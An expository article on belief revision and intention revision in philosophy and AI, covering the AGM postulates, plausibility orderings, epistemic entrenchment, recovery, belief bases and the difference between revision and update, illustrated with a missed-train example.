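# Belief revision and intention revision: how agents change their minds and their goals on learning they were mistaken

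## Beliefs, goals and intentions, and how each can be mistaken

Belief revision is the study of how an agent, human or artificial, should change its beliefs when it receives information that conflicts with them. Intention revision is the study of how the agent should then change what it has decided to do. Belief revision took shape in the 1980s, when philosophers and computer scientists found that they were working on much the same problem. Some of the philosophers had started from the repeal of laws in legal codes, and the computer scientists needed to update databases. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Belief Change*, trace most of the later work to a single 1985 article by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Intention revision is a younger and far smaller subject, and it depends on belief revision because most decisions are based on beliefs.

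A woman intends to catch the nine o'clock train to a meeting in another city, but before she leaves home she learns that the train is not running. Her goal of being at the meeting is as good as before. Only her means of getting there has failed, so she will look for a bus or somebody with a car.

Suppose instead that the train is running but the meeting was yesterday. She could still carry out her intention to catch the nine o'clock train, but the goal behind it is gone, because that goal depended on a false belief about the date.

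Or suppose that the train is running and the meeting is today, but she discovers that the meeting was never worth attending. It is less clear what kind of mistake this is. She may have held another false belief, such as that the committee would vote on her budget. But she may also have had all the facts and cared about the wrong thing, in which case the mistake concerns the worth of the goal itself.

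A correction can also affect more than the plan it first changes. In *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010) describe an agent in Paris who plans to take a taxi to Orly airport, have lunch there and fly to London to see a colleague. The colleague phones and says she has left London. The agent drops his belief that she is there, his desire to go and his intention to fly, and with it his intention to have lunch at the airport. He is still hungry, so he forms a new intention to eat at home. In a variant of the story, his wife insists that he take the bus. He then swaps one intention for another and picks up some food to eat on the way, but his beliefs and desires stay the same.

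### Four attitudes

To believe a sentence is to accept it as true. According to Fermé and Hansson, an agent whose beliefs are consistent believes a given sentence, disbelieves it (believes its negation), or has not settled the matter. The woman believes that the train is running and may have no view on whether it has a buffet car.

A desire is something an agent wants, and desires may conflict. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) gives the example of wanting to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. Having both desires is not irrational, but intending to do both would be.

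A goal is a state of affairs that the agent has chosen to pursue. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) is an early formal account of agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). In this account, an agent's goals must be consistent with one another, and the agent must believe them achievable. Desires don't have to meet either condition.

An intention is a course of action or an outcome that an agent has committed to and makes further plans around. Writers differ on how to define it more exactly. Grant and colleagues pair an action with the result it should bring about, while Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, pair the action with a time. Roy, in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, does not distinguish what an agent intends from its goal. The choice of definition matters in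 the train case. If the woman's diary contains only "train, nine o'clock", nothing in that entry connects it with the meeting, so the entry stays when she learns that the meeting was yesterday.

A belief is mistaken when it is false. An intention is neither true nor false, but it can be mistaken because the agent cannot carry it out, because the intended action will not produce the intended result, or because it serves a goal the agent no longer has reason to pursue. A goal can rest on a false belief, and it can also be a poor thing to want. Philosophers disagree about whether a basic desire, one that rests on no belief, can be mistaken. An agent can also make a mistake in carrying out an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn. This person needs to correct their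 course and their belief that this is the way, but not their intention.

### The view that belief and desire are enough

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers of action saw no need to treat intention as a separate state of mind. In a 1963 paper, Donald Davidson held that someone acts intentionally when her action is related in the right way to a desire and a belief. For example, a woman who raises her arm may want a cab and believe that raising her arm will get her one. Others extended the idea to intentions about future actions. Bratman lists Robert Audi, Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland among those who explicitly reduced intending to some combination of desires and beliefs.

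Standard decision theory has the same shape. An agent has a probability P(s) for each state s that the world might be in, and a utility u(a, s) for the result of doing a in that state. It picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

The probabilities stand for beliefs and the utilities for desires, but no term stands for what the agent has already decided. Roy notes that it is highly debatable whether adjusting the preferences or utilities would be enough to add commitments to such a framework.

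If this view is right, intention revision is hardly a separate problem. When the woman learns that the train is not running, she lowers its probability to zero, recalculates, and takes the bus if that comes out best. If she learns that the meeting was yesterday, she recalculates and stays at home. Davidson later accepted that people can intend to do things they have not yet taken any step toward, and he came to treat an intention as an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. But he still wrote that a present intention about the future is "like an interim report" on what seems desirable given current beliefs, and that there is no general reason to act on it once those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

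Davidson's later view has difficulty explaining how people choose between equally good options, as they often do. Suppose two trains would suit the woman equally well. If intending an action means judging it better than every alternative, she cannot intend to take either train, since she knows that neither is better. If it only means judging the action no worse than any alternative, she intends to take both, which she knows is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this argument of Bratman's and a reply by Eugene Chislenko, who thinks that an agent facing a tie can simply drift until one option stands out. Drifting works for a donkey that ends up slightly nearer to one bale of hay, but it works less well when the options differ so much in kind that a small improvement to one does not break the tie.

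Another difficulty is that a person can want to go to a meeting, and expect to end up going, while she is still deciding whether to go. She has the desire and the belief but does not yet intend to go.

### Intentions as parts of plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) argued that intentions are distinct mental states that cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. He began by asking why people decide things in advance. He gives two reasons in a later summary of the theory, *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Deliberation takes time, and people may have little of it when they need to act. They also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, which they can do only if some questions about the future are already settled.

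His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it does not yet include a way to get to the airport. Since he intends to fly, he has to find one in time. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he does not consider it further. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. His choice still depends on his beliefs and desires, but his earlier intentions have limited the options he considers.

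On this account, intentions have four features. They settle what the agent will do, even when the options are equally attractive. They must be jointly achievable, given what the agent believes. Someone who intends an end and believes that a certain step is necessary for it must also intend that step. Finally, agents normally keep their intentions and reconsider them only in exceptional cases. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which turned the theory into a design for artificial agents, adds that an agent can build on its own plans. Once it has decided to attend a meeting, it can plan the rest of the day on the assumption that it will be there. This is useful, but it also means that one mistake can damage several plans.

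Bratman rejected the simpler view that a past decision is one more reason to act. He thought it too weak, because someone who intends an end cannot treat the need for means as just one consideration among many, and too strong, because a foolish decision could then provide the deciding reason to carry it out. He held that an intention's rational force ultimately depends on how much the practice of planning as a whole helps people get what they rationally want.

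That answer is open to an old objection to rules. Either the benefits of the practice carry over to each act under it, and so intentions are reasons after all, or they do not, and then a person may have good grounds for keeping a habit of reasoning that is irrational in a particular case. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, conclude that there are no special requirements of consistency and coherence on intentions, only the ordinary reasons for acting one way or another. Others, such as Neil Sinhababu, have returned to reducing intention to desire and belief.

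In his later work Bratman adopted John Broome's formulation, on which it is irrational to combine intending an end, believing that the means are necessary, and not intending the means. An agent can resolve this equally well by intending the means or by giving up the end. So when the woman learns at home that her train is not running, she can infer from the requirement that something in her plan has to change, but she needs a theory of intention revision to determine what.

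The dispute has a counterpart in artificial intelligence. In their survey of theories of agency, Wooldridge and Jennings contrast Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who defined intention in terms of beliefs and goals, with Rao and Georgeff, who treated all three as basic. How an agent should correct a plan probably depends less on whether intention is basic than on the agent's limits. Bratman and colleagues allow that choosing by expected utility at every instant may be a plausible model of an agent with unlimited resources. Such an agent could start again from corrected beliefs without losing anything. A person who has booked a cab, arranged for a colleague to meet her and moved her afternoon appointments stands to lose a good deal by starting again, and a theory that does not represent her intentions cannot account for that loss.

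### Possible situations and consistency

Three sentences are enough to show the little logic that the theory of belief revision needs: "the nine o'clock train is running" (t), "the meeting is today" (m) and "there is a bus that arrives in time" (b). A possible situation is an assignment of true or false to each sentence, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. Logicians usually call them possible worlds, though each specifies only which of the chosen sentences are true.

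A set of sentences is consistent if at least one situation makes all of them true. A sentence is a logical consequence of a set if it is true in every situation that makes the whole set true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) defines a belief set as a set of sentences K that contains all its own consequences, written K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of consequences of K. No one believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as what someone is committed to believing, which is more than what they actually have in mind.

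Each belief set corresponds to exactly one set of situations, those in which everything the agent believes is true. The agent leaves these situations open. The woman believes t and m and has no opinion about b, so she leaves open two of the eight situations, one with a bus and one without. Her belief set also contains "either the meeting is today or there is a bus", because that is true in both. If she believed more, she would leave fewer situations open.

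Now she learns that the train is not running. If she just adds this to her belief set, no situation fits all her beliefs, since none makes t both true and false. Every sentence then follows, including "the meeting is today" and "the meeting is not today", so her beliefs can no longer help her decide anything. She has to give up t. There are four situations in which the train is not running, and in two of these the meeting is not today. Most people would say that she should keep her belief about the date, because news about a train is no reason to doubt it. But consistency alone does not require this, since she could give up the date as well and still be consistent.

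The same apparatus can partly handle intentions. She can carry out her intention to catch the nine o'clock train only in situations where the train is running. Once she has ruled those out, a formal test can detect that the intention conflicts with her beliefs. But the eight situations don't include what she wants or why. If the meeting was yesterday, there are still open situations in which she catches the train, so testing whether she can catch it won't reveal that she has no reason to.

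### The order of the task

An agent that learns it was wrong has to correct the belief first, then look for intentions that the corrected beliefs undermine. Grant and colleagues treat the point between these steps as a separate mental state, in which the agent's beliefs are consistent again but it has not yet adjusted its intentions to them. Next the agent decides whether an affected intention is worth reconsidering. If it is, the agent may keep, drop or replace it. The agent turns to the goal last. If her train is cancelled, the woman can usually stop revising her plans once she has found a bus. But if the meeting was yesterday, or was never worth attending, finding another way there won't help, and she has to reconsider the goal.

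## Correcting a false belief with the least change

When the woman gives up her belief about the train, consistency alone does not determine how many of her other beliefs she should keep. The standard theory of how much to keep is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985).

AGM has three operations on a belief set K. In expansion, the agent adds a sentence p and removes nothing. The result, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), contains p, the old beliefs and everything that follows from them together. In contraction, K ÷ p, the agent stops believing p without coming to believe the opposite. It must remove p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. In revision, K * p, the agent adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

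An agent can revise by p in two steps, first giving up not-p and then adding p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Logicians call this the Levi identity, after Isaac Levi. The woman first stops believing that the train is running, which leaves her with no belief either way, and then adds the belief that it is not running. The Harper identity conversely defines contraction in terms of revision: K ÷ p = K ∩ (K * ¬p). To give up p, the agent keeps only the beliefs it would still hold if it came to believe that p is false.

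### Choosing what to give up

Expansion has only one possible result, but contraction usually has several. Suppose the woman still believes both t (the train is running) and m (the meeting is today), and a colleague tells her that the nine o'clock train never runs on the day the committee meets. This news implies that t and m are not both true, so she has to give up "t and m" before she can accept it.

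She could look for the largest parts of her belief set from which "t and m" no longer follows. If t and m are the only basic sentences in her language, there are three. One keeps t and drops m, another keeps m and drops t, and the third drops both but keeps the belief that t and m are either both true or both false. Restoring to any of these parts any belief it lost would make "t and m" follow again.

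Keeping exactly one of these parts loses the least information, but an agent that revises this way ends up with an opinion on every question whenever the news contradicts what it believed. *Rational Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1991) describes this as the worst problem with the method. In the simple case where she learns that the train is not running, she may have no idea whether there is a bus. The smallest possible contraction still adds only one situation to those she leaves open, and in that situation there either is a bus or there isn't. When she then adds the news, only that situation remains, so she comes to believe either that there is a bus or that there isn't, even though the news was only about the train.

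If the agent instead keeps only what all the largest parts have in common, it gives up too much. It loses every belief that does not follow from the news itself, so the woman would forget what day the meeting is.

AGM's solution, partial meet contraction, lies between these. The agent selects the best of the largest parts and keeps the beliefs they share. If the woman selects the part with t and the part with m, she keeps "t or m". After adding the colleague's news, she believes that exactly one of t and m is true. If she selects only the part with m, she ends up believing "m and not t".

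Alchourrón and colleagues proved that the contractions built in this way are exactly those that satisfy six basic postulates. Two further postulates, about giving up a conjunction, hold exactly when the agent selects the best parts by a transitive ranking. (A ranking is transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x ranks at least as high as z.)

### Six postulates for revision

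AGM also has eight postulates for revision. In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon reduced them to six for languages with finitely many basic sentences, in which a single sentence can express everything an agent believes. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) uses φ for the agent's old beliefs, α for the news, and φ ∘ α for the revised beliefs; ⊨ means "entails" and ≡ means "is logically equivalent to".

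1. φ ∘ α ⊨ α. The agent accepts the news.
2. If φ ∧ α is consistent, then φ ∘ α ≡ φ ∧ α. If the news does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing.
3. If α is consistent, then φ ∘ α is consistent. The agent ends up with consistent beliefs unless the news contradicts itself.
4. If φ₁ ≡ φ₂ and α ≡ β, then φ₁ ∘ α ≡ φ₂ ∘ β. Only the content of the beliefs and the news matters, and their wording makes no difference.
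5. (φ ∘ α) ∧ β ⊨ φ ∘ (α ∧ β). Anything the agent would believe after revising by α and β together, it would also believe if it revised by α and then simply added β.
6. If (φ ∘ α) ∧ β is consistent, then φ ∘ (α ∧ β) ⊨ (φ ∘ α) ∧ β. The converse also holds, as long as β does not contradict what the agent believes after revising by α.

One of the eight AGM postulates requires the result to be closed under logical consequence. Katsuno and Mendelzon don't need it, because they represent beliefs as a single sentence, which already stands for all its consequences. Their second postulate also combines two of AGM's.

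Suppose the colleague's news leaves the woman believing that exactly one of t and m is true. She then sees the train on the departures board. This is compatible with her revised beliefs, so she adds it and concludes that the meeting is not today. The last two postulates, 5 and 6, require her to reach the same conclusion if she learns both things at once. They apply only when the second piece of news is compatible with her revised beliefs. Handling a second piece of news that contradicts those beliefs requires a theory of repeated revision.

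Falakh and colleagues rank the principles behind the postulates. Accepting the new information comes first, then consistency, then keeping old beliefs where the first two allow it. Researchers studying intention revision later wrote postulates that follow the same pattern.

### Plausibility orderings

The postulates restrict the results of revision without providing a way to compute them. The representation theorem of Katsuno and Mendelzon does provide one. It uses a plausibility ordering, which ranks all possible situations and allows ties. Peppas, Williams and Antoniou (2024), in *Revision Operators with Compact Representations*, call an ordering faithful to a belief set K if the situations that K leaves open are tied for first place and every other situation ranks below them. According to the theorem, a method of revision satisfies the postulates exactly when there is a faithful ordering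 for each belief set such that

[K * α] = min([α], ≤)

Here [α] is the set of situations in which α is true, and min picks out the most plausible of them. The agent keeps the most plausible situations in which the news is true and believes whatever is true in all of them. Adam Grove had proved a similar result in 1988, picturing the ordering as a set of spheres around the situations consistent with the agent's beliefs.

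Revising by an ordering satisfies the postulates. The agent chooses only among situations in which the news is true, so it accepts the news. If some of the situations it already left open fit the news, these outrank all others that fit, so it keeps exactly those. If the news is consistent, at least one situation fits it, and a finite set of ranked situations always has a top rank, so the new beliefs are consistent. Wording makes no difference because the method works only with sets of situations. For postulates 5 and 6, suppose that β is true in some of the most plausible α-situations. Those are also the most plausible situations in which α and β are both true, because any such situation that outranked them would be an α-situation more plausible than the most plausible ones.

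The other direction starts with a method that satisfies the postulates and derives the ordering from its results. For any two situations w and v, a finite language has a sentence that is true in these two and no others. By postulates 1 and 3, revising by that sentence leaves open w, v or both. We count w as at least as plausible as v if the result leaves w open. This compares every pair, and postulate 2 guarantees that the situations the agent already left open come first.

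The comparisons are also transitive. Suppose that w is at least as plausible as v, and v at least as plausible as u, and revise by a sentence true in exactly these three situations. By postulates 5 and 6, if the result leaves open at least one member of a pair, revising by that pair alone leaves open the same members. If the result ruled out w but left v open, revising by w and v alone would leave only v, which contradicts the first assumption. If it left only u, revising by v and u alone would leave only u, which contradicts the second. So the result leaves w open, and w is at least as plausible as u. A similar argument shows that after any news α, the method leaves open exactly the top-ranked α-situations.

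The proof needs a sentence for every pair and every triple of situations, and some languages used in computing don't have them. Falakh and colleagues discuss one such language, Horn logic, whose sentences are rules of the form "if these things are true, then so is that". Some methods of revision in Horn logic satisfy the postulates even though their plausibility comparisons run in a circle. Falakh and colleagues show that this cannot happen in a logic that lets one join any two sentences with "or".

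*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) states the theorem for revision and a matching one for contraction. To give up p, the agent keeps all the situations it already considered possible and adds the most plausible ones in which p is false.

### Which belief was the mistake

The woman believes t and m and has learned that they are not both true. Three situations are consistent with what she has learned. The table gives two rankings of their plausibility, with 1 as the most plausible.

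| Situation | Counting changed facts | Trusting the calendar more than the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| The train is running and the meeting is today | 1 | 1 |
| The train is not running and the meeting is today | 2 | 2 |
| The train is running and the meeting is not today | 2 | 3 |
| The train is not running and the meeting is not today | 3 | 4 |

The ranking by changed facts comes from Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*. His method starts from the situations that the agent considers possible and changes one fact at a time, in every possible way, until some of the resulting situations fit the news. Here one change is enough, and it can produce either of two situations, so the woman concludes that exactly one of her beliefs was true. Dalal compared his method with four earlier ones on an example of the same form. Under all four, the agent concludes only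 that the two sentences were not both true, so both could have been false.

Dalal's method treats all facts alike. Peppas and colleagues let the user rank the basic sentences by how readily the agent should give them up. Their method still counts changes first, then uses the ranking to break ties. If the woman trusts her calendar more than the timetable, a change to the train is more plausible than a change to the date, so she concludes that the meeting is today and the train is not running.

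Both rankings are faithful to her old beliefs, so both results satisfy all the postulates. For this one revision, the postulates require only that she accept the news and stay consistent, so they don't determine which belief was the mistake. Three situations fit the news, and she could leave open any one, any two or all three. Each of these seven results comes from some faithful ordering. An ordering could even put the last situation in the table second, and then she would conclude that both her beliefs were false. "Minimal change" thus means less in AGM than in ordinary speech. When news contradicts the old beliefs, the postulates mainly constrain how the agent's responses to different pieces of news relate to one another.

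Dalal and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both describe an extreme case that also satisfies the postulates, in which an agent throws away all its old beliefs whenever the news contradicts any of them, and keeps only the news and its consequences. In 1999 Rohit Parikh proposed an extra postulate to prevent this. Roughly, if an agent's beliefs divide into parts that share no basic sentences, news about one part should not change the others. News that the train is cancelled would then not change the woman's belief about the date. Peppas and colleagues prove that their methods satisfy Parikh's postulate. But the postulate doesn't help with the colleague's news, which concerns both the train and the date.

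Gärdenfors described the missing information as a ranking of sentences instead of situations. He called it epistemic entrenchment. The more entrenched a belief is, the less readily the agent gives it up. The ranking must be transitive, and it must satisfy four other conditions:

- A sentence is never more entrenched than its consequences.
- A conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of its parts.
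- If the agent's beliefs are consistent, the sentences it does not believe are the least entrenched of all.
- Only logical truths can be the most entrenched of all.

When an agent gives up p, it keeps another belief q if and only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. If p is a logical truth, the agent cannot give it up and keeps all its beliefs. For the woman, the conditions imply that "t and m" is as entrenched as the less entrenched of t and m. If t is less entrenched than m, she gives up t and keeps m. If they are equally entrenched, she gives up both, though she may keep "t or m". Entrenchment and plausibility orderings produce the same revisions, because a belief is more entrenched when the situations in which it is false are less plausible.

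Gärdenfors wanted agents to keep the beliefs with the most explanatory power and informational value, so a law of nature would normally outrank a single observation. This is a reasonable way to decide which belief is most useful to the agent, but less clearly a good way to find the false one, since the woman may rely on her calendar for everything and still have written the meeting on the wrong page.

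Doyle objected that agents seldom have a complete ranking of either kind. An agent may favor beliefs that are more recent, more specific or from a better authority, but each of these criteria ranks only some beliefs, and they can conflict. For example, the timetable comes from the railway company, but the woman checked her calendar this morning. Doyle adapted results from the economic theory of voting to show that no method of combining such partial rankings satisfies every condition one would want. He also saw no reason why there must always be one correct result.

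Some later researchers accept these points. Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz dropped the requirement that any two sentences be comparable, and allowed several acceptable ways to revise beliefs in response to the same news. Peppas and colleagues kept complete orderings but reduced the work of specifying them. With three basic sentences, there are eight possible situations and 255 consistent belief sets, and each belief set needs its own ordering of the situations. In their system, one ranking of the three sentences generates all 255 orderings.

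### News that the agent does not believe

Postulate 1 requires the agent to accept whatever it hears. If somebody tells the woman that the railway closed last year, she has to believe it, even if she has taken many trains since. If the news contradicts itself, she has to believe every sentence in the language.

AGM's defenders can reply that the theory applies only after the agent has decided to trust the news. Falakh and colleagues describe a setting in which the news is correct beyond doubt and the old beliefs may be wrong. But in the example of the colleague's remark, the woman could doubt the timetable, the calendar or the colleague, and the theory rules out the last of these by assuming that the colleague is right.

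In several theories, the agent decides whether to accept the news, or how much of it, before revising. In credibility-limited revision, the agent has a set C of sentences that it is willing to accept. If the news p is in C, it revises by p as usual, and if not, it changes nothing. In David Makinson's screened revision, the agent has core beliefs that it will never give up, and it rejects any news that contradicts them. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of the news. If the woman is told that her train and every other train this week are cancelled, she might believe only that her own train is cancelled. Formally, she revises by f(p) instead of p, where f(p) is usually a weaker sentence that follows from p.

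These theories keep most of AGM's machinery, and researchers are still extending them. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) replaces the usual plausibility ordering with other kinds of ordering and examines how revision then behaves. The logic determines what follows from a judgement about credibility, but the agent still has to make that judgement by supplying the set C, the core beliefs or the function f, just as it has to supply the plausibility ordering.

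### Giving up a belief and getting it back

The most disputed AGM postulate concerns contraction. It is called recovery:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

In AGM contraction, an agent that gives up a belief p and then adds it back recovers all its original beliefs. This seems right for someone who thinks she has a dollar in her pocket, comes to doubt it, and then finds the dollar. It happens because the only situations the agent newly considers possible when it gives up p are ones in which p is false, and adding p back rules out exactly those.

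The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two counterexamples to recovery. In one, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells her that the book is a novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later she learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for this was the novel.

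In the other example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. He receives information that makes him give up the belief that George is a criminal, so he must also give up the belief that George is a mass murderer. Then he learns that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, recovery requires him to believe again that George is a mass murderer.

One can answer that the friend's remark made the reader stop trusting the book as well as give up one sentence, and that if the theory represented this loss of trust, her beliefs about the son and daughter would not return. This is a fair defence of the postulate as a statement about logic, but making it means accepting that a belief set does not contain enough information to model the case.

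Others have tried to do without recovery. One proposal requires only that every belief the agent gives up contributed in some way to its believing p. For belief sets, this implies recovery, though it seems weaker. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, in which the agent keeps only beliefs that are more entrenched than p. It violates recovery, but it makes unrelated beliefs depend on each other. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, if she can give up the first belief and keep the second, she cannot give up the second and keep the first. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction for belief sets that avoids recovery.

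The dispute over recovery matters less when an agent replaces a false belief than when it only gives the belief up. By AGM's standards, a contraction that violates recovery lets in extra situations in which the sentence given up is true. In a revision, the agent gives up not-p and then adds p, which rules out every situation in which not-p is true, including the extra ones. A contraction with recovery and one without it can therefore lead to the same revision. The counterexamples to recovery affect an agent that gives up a belief without adopting its negation, like the reader who has learned only that her book is a novel.

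### Beliefs and the reasons for them

The Cleopatra example works because the reader had one reason for several beliefs and lost it. A belief set doesn't record reasons, so it treats "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*" and "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" the same way, though almost everyone who holds the second belief holds it only because of the first.

A belief base separates the beliefs an agent holds independently from those that merely follow from them. It is a set of sentences, usually finite, containing only the independent beliefs. The agent changes the base and loses any derived belief that it no longer supports. Recovery fails for belief bases, because removing a belief and then adding it back may not restore the others lost with it. If someone's base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads", giving up the first means giving up the second too, since a coin that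 landed heads must have been tossed. If she then adds "the coin was tossed" back, the belief about heads does not return.

Two agents with the same beliefs can also respond differently to the same news. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two independent beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first and his basic belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. An AGM theorist can reproduce this by giving the two men different plausibility orderings, but their responses differ because they came by the belief about Ms Smith in different ways.

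Dalal had considered this kind of sensitivity a defect. He found it counter-intuitive that two of the earlier methods he examined gave different answers depending on whether a database stored "a" and "b" as separate entries or "a and b" as a single one. But the difference is reasonable if the entries record independent pieces of information, because storing them separately then shows that one can be false without the other. It is a defect if the division is an accident of how somebody typed them in.

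Computer scientists had been recording reasons for beliefs since the 1970s. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes the system he published in 1979, which stores each reason as a rule with three parts: the sentences that must be believed, the sentences that must not be believed, and the conclusion. For example, if the timetable lists the nine o'clock train and the system has no belief that it has been cancelled, one rule might let the system conclude that the train is running. A second rule might let it conclude from this that she can reach the city by noon. The system believes a sentence only if a non-circular chain of rules supports it. When it learns of the cancellation, the first rule stops applying, so the system drops both conclusions. But if a bus would also get her there by noon, a separate rule supports the second conclusion and the system keeps it.

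Philosophers call this the foundations approach and contrast it with the coherence approach, in which a belief only needs to fit with the agent's other beliefs. Gilbert Harman and Gärdenfors preferred coherence, pointing to experiments in which people forgot why they believed something and went on believing it after the original evidence had been discredited. Harman added that a person may keep a belief until she has a particular reason to doubt it, which he thought the foundations approach denied. Gärdenfors (1990) argued in *The dynamics of belief systems* that recording reasons is not worth the effort. As Doyle quotes him, it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and people seldom have to withdraw a justification.

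Gärdenfors also thought that entrenchment could take the place of reasons. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If it stops believing in the rain, whether it should keep its belief about the hat depends on which is more entrenched, "it is raining or Oscar has no hat on" or "it is raining or Oscar has his hat on". If Oscar wears his hat only because of the rain, the first is more entrenched, and the agent gives up its belief about the hat. If he wears it in all weathers, the second is more entrenched, and the agent keeps the belief.

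Doyle answered each of these points. He argued that a computer system need not imitate human forgetfulness. A system of reasons can follow Harman's principle if every belief has an extra rule that supports it until someone challenges it. If an entrenchment ordering contains all the information in the reasons, it has to change whenever they do, so updating it should take about as much work as updating them. A new inference is also easier to record as a reason than as a change to a ranking of every sentence. These replies are strong on practical grounds, although Doyle admitted that he had no exact analysis of how much work it takes to update an ordering.

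Alvaro del Val then proved, in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (1994), that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. This supports Gärdenfors's claim that an ordering can stand in for reasons, but it also removes much of the reason to prefer either approach on principle. Even the label "coherence" may not suit AGM. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing beliefs as a logically closed set. It attributes the incompatibility to the failure to distinguish derived beliefs from the others, and suggests that coherence should be required of the beliefs that are not derived.

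The equivalence doesn't tell an agent how to obtain the right ordering. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that a theory can't explain rational revision using only an agent's beliefs and the logical relations between them. In their view, the theory must also take into account the arguments behind those beliefs and how later information can defeat them. For example, if the woman copied the train time from last year's leaflet, she should doubt the train time first, but if she wrote down the date of the meeting while half asleep, she should doubt the date first. Her belief set, which contains t and m, is the same in both cases.

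## Corrections that follow one another, and news that the world has changed

If the woman copied the train time from last year's leaflet, she was wrong all along, but if the railway cancelled the train ten minutes ago, her belief was true when she formed it. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon said that an agent revises its beliefs when it gets new information about a world that has stayed the same, and updates them when the world has changed. They argued that the AGM postulates suit revision but need drastic changes to describe update.

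### The book and the magazine

Aravanis (2021) retells their main example in *Relevance in Belief Update*. Someone looks into a badly lit room and sees a book and a magazine, one on the floor and the other on the table, but can't tell which is which. She therefore considers two situations possible. When she learns that the book is on the floor, only one of them fits, so she concludes that the magazine is on the table. Every AGM revision gives this answer, because the news doesn't contradict anything she believed.

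Suppose instead that she sends in a robot to put the book on the floor, and it succeeds. She again learns that the book is on the floor, but this time she can't tell where the magazine is. If the book was already on the floor, the robot did nothing and the magazine is on the table. If the magazine was on the floor, both are there now. An agent that used AGM revision here would still conclude that the magazine is on the table, which would be wrong if the magazine had started on the floor.

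Revision uses one plausibility ordering for the whole belief set. Update uses a separate ordering ≤_w for each situation w that the agent considers possible:

[K ⋄ α] = the union, over all w in [K], of min([α], ≤_w)

To update, the agent takes each situation it considers possible, finds the nearest situations in which the news is true, and treats all of these as possible. Each situation is nearest to itself, so a situation in which the news is already true stays unchanged. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved a representation theorem for update like the one for revision, except that the orderings need not compare every pair of situations.

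An agent with contradictory beliefs considers no situation possible. Update only changes the situations the agent considers possible, so the beliefs stay contradictory. Revision would make them consistent, provided the news itself is consistent.

### Asking "was I wrong?"

Suppose the woman sees on the departures board that her train is not running. If her timetable was out of date, she was wrong when she made her plan, and she should also doubt the return train, which she found in the same timetable. If the railway cancelled the train this morning because of a fault, she made no mistake, and she has no new reason to distrust the timetable. Either way she stops believing that the train is running, so she can't tell from her new belief about the train whether to look for other errors.

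Lang argues in *Belief Update Revisited* that the contrast between a static and a changing world is too simple. AGM revision can handle change if the sentences carry dates. In one of his examples, Alice heads the computer science laboratory on Monday and Bob heads the mathematics laboratory. On Tuesday the agent learns that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday it learns that Charles now heads the mathematics laboratory. If the agent assumes that people tend to stay in their posts, it concludes by revision that Bob resigned on Tuesday and that Alice still heads her laboratory.

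The usual methods of update don't reach this conclusion. On Tuesday the agent considered it possible that Alice had resigned and Bob had not. On Wednesday it should rule that situation out, but update keeps it and puts Charles in Bob's place. Because update changes each possible situation separately and discards none, it can't use later news to correct beliefs about the past. Lang therefore interprets updating by α as predicting what happens when a robot carries out the action "make α true" and does not report back. On this reading, an agent needs to use revision to find out whether it was wrong, even when the world has changed.

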